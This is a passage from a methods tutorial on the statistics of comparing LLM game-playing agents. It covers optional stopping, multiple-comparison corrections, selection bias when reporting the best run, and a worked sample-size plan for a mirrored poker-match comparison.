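The top three intervals overlap, so the table doesn't establish which of the three is best. But overlap is only a rough guide, because the standard error of a difference between independent ratings is less than the sum of their standard errors. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol has a *z* of about 1.7. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5, *z* is 1.97, just past the usual threshold, even though their intervals overlap by 13 points. Bootstrapping the difference directly, with mirrored matches grouped by seed, would be better.

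All three are clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 has a *z* of about 3.

GPT-6 Astra's 22-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means that it would win about 53% of their matches. Confirming such a small edge from head-to-head matches alone, with 80% power and no gain from mirroring, would take about 2,000 matches and cost around $70,000. For most purposes, it would be enough to know that the two are close. In the overall ranking, only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs have a reliable order.

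### Stopping when ahead

An evaluator who checks the results during a comparison and stops as soon as *z* reaches 1.96 will too often find a difference that isn't real. If the two agents are equally good, the chance of wrongly finding a difference is 5% with one check, but 14% with five evenly spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. An evaluator who plans five checks in advance can keep the total chance at 5% by requiring a *z* of about 2.41 at each one.

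Early stopping also exaggerates the winner's lead, because a comparison is more likely to stop just after a lucky run. In pairs that continue, the lead tends to shrink. Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler ran 2,081 more episodes between models from the first release, and the results were closer to even than the old ratings had predicted. The scheduler requests more matches only for pairs without high confidence, so it disproportionately selected pairs whose true gap was smaller than it had first appeared.

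### Many comparisons

Testing many pairs has a similar effect. The 28 models in the poker table form 378 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 95% level would still produce about 19 "significant" differences.

Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/378, the next with 0.05/377 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. This limits the chance of even one false difference to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false differences among those the evaluator reports. *evalci* applies either method to every pair tested, so leaving some comparisons out of a report doesn't make the others look more significant.

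GPT-5.6 Sol's 118–82 record against Claude Opus 5 has a *p*-value of about 0.01. That is good evidence if the evaluator planned that comparison in advance, but weak evidence if someone searched all 378 pairs for a striking result. In that case, Holm's method would start by comparing the smallest *p*-value with a threshold of 0.00013.

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* gives 120 confidence intervals, one for each agent in each game. Even if all of them are correct 95% intervals, we should expect about six to miss the true value. Each score is based on 12 appearances, so an agent that seems unusually good at one game may just have been lucky there.

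Patterns among several agents can also come from luck. *Alpha-Kitten* reports that 15% of the groups of three among its top 20 agents formed a cycle like the one in the earlier poker example. Three exactly equal agents would form a cycle one time in four, so cycles show that agents have different strengths against different opponents only if the margins between the agents are larger than the noise.

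### Reporting the best of several

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an agent, each over 200 independent matches, and every version has a true win rate of 50%. Each observed win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will be about 55% on average. The ordinary 95% interval for that version doesn't correct for picking the best result, because it assumes the developer chose the version before seeing the results.

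As with play-outs, the remedy is to test the chosen version again on new seeds and report only those matches. If a comparison uses one agent's best score from several runs, the other agent should have the same number of runs, and the report should include the averages too.

### A plan for two agents

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agent 1 is better than agent 2 at 100-hand poker matches, and the smallest average lead that would matter to them is 15 big blinds per 100 hands. One observation is one seed played from both seats, scored as agent 1's lead averaged across the two matches. The pilot figures here are made up.

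1. **Run a pilot.** Play 30 seeds from both seats, twice each, for a total of 120 matches. This gives two results for every seed, *D*₁ and *D*₂.
2. **Estimate the variances.** The average of (*D*₁ − *D*₂)²/2 estimates B, here 4,900. The variance of the 30 seed averages estimates A + B/2, here 3,450, so A is about 1,000.
3. **Choose the number of seeds.** For 80% power, S = 2.8² × (A + B/R)/15². One play from each seat requires 206 seeds and 412 matches. Two plays from each seat require only 121 seeds but 484 matches, so new seeds are the better choice.
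4. **Add a margin.** The pilot's estimate of the total variance could easily be off by 20%. The evaluator rounds up to 250 new seeds, or 500 matches, which would cost about $18,000 at Game Arena's average price.
5. **Test the analysis.** Let two copies of an ordinary poker program play many mirrored matches and run the full analysis on them repeatedly. It should report a significant difference about 5% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check with two samples from the same model.
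6. **Fix everything else.** Before the main matches, write down the versions of both agents, the harness, the rule for failed calls and the treatment of missing matches. The main result will be the mean over all 250 seeds, with a 95% interval from a cluster bootstrap and no early stopping. The pilot seeds stay out of it.

If the pilot variances are right, the standard error will be about 4.9 big blinds per 100 hands. If agent 1 led by 12, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 21.5, so agent 1 would be better, but its true lead could be smaller than 15. If it led by 3, the interval would run from −6.5 to 12.5, which rules out a lead of 15 for either agent. Because the evaluator set that limit beforehand, they could call the agents equivalent for this purpose, although the result wouldn't show that the agents are equal.

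A lead of 7 would have an interval from −2.5 to 16.5, which would leave both questions open. Adding matches until the interval excludes zero would bring back the problem of stopping when ahead. The evaluator can instead publish the uncertain result or plan a second experiment with its own seeds and a fixed size.
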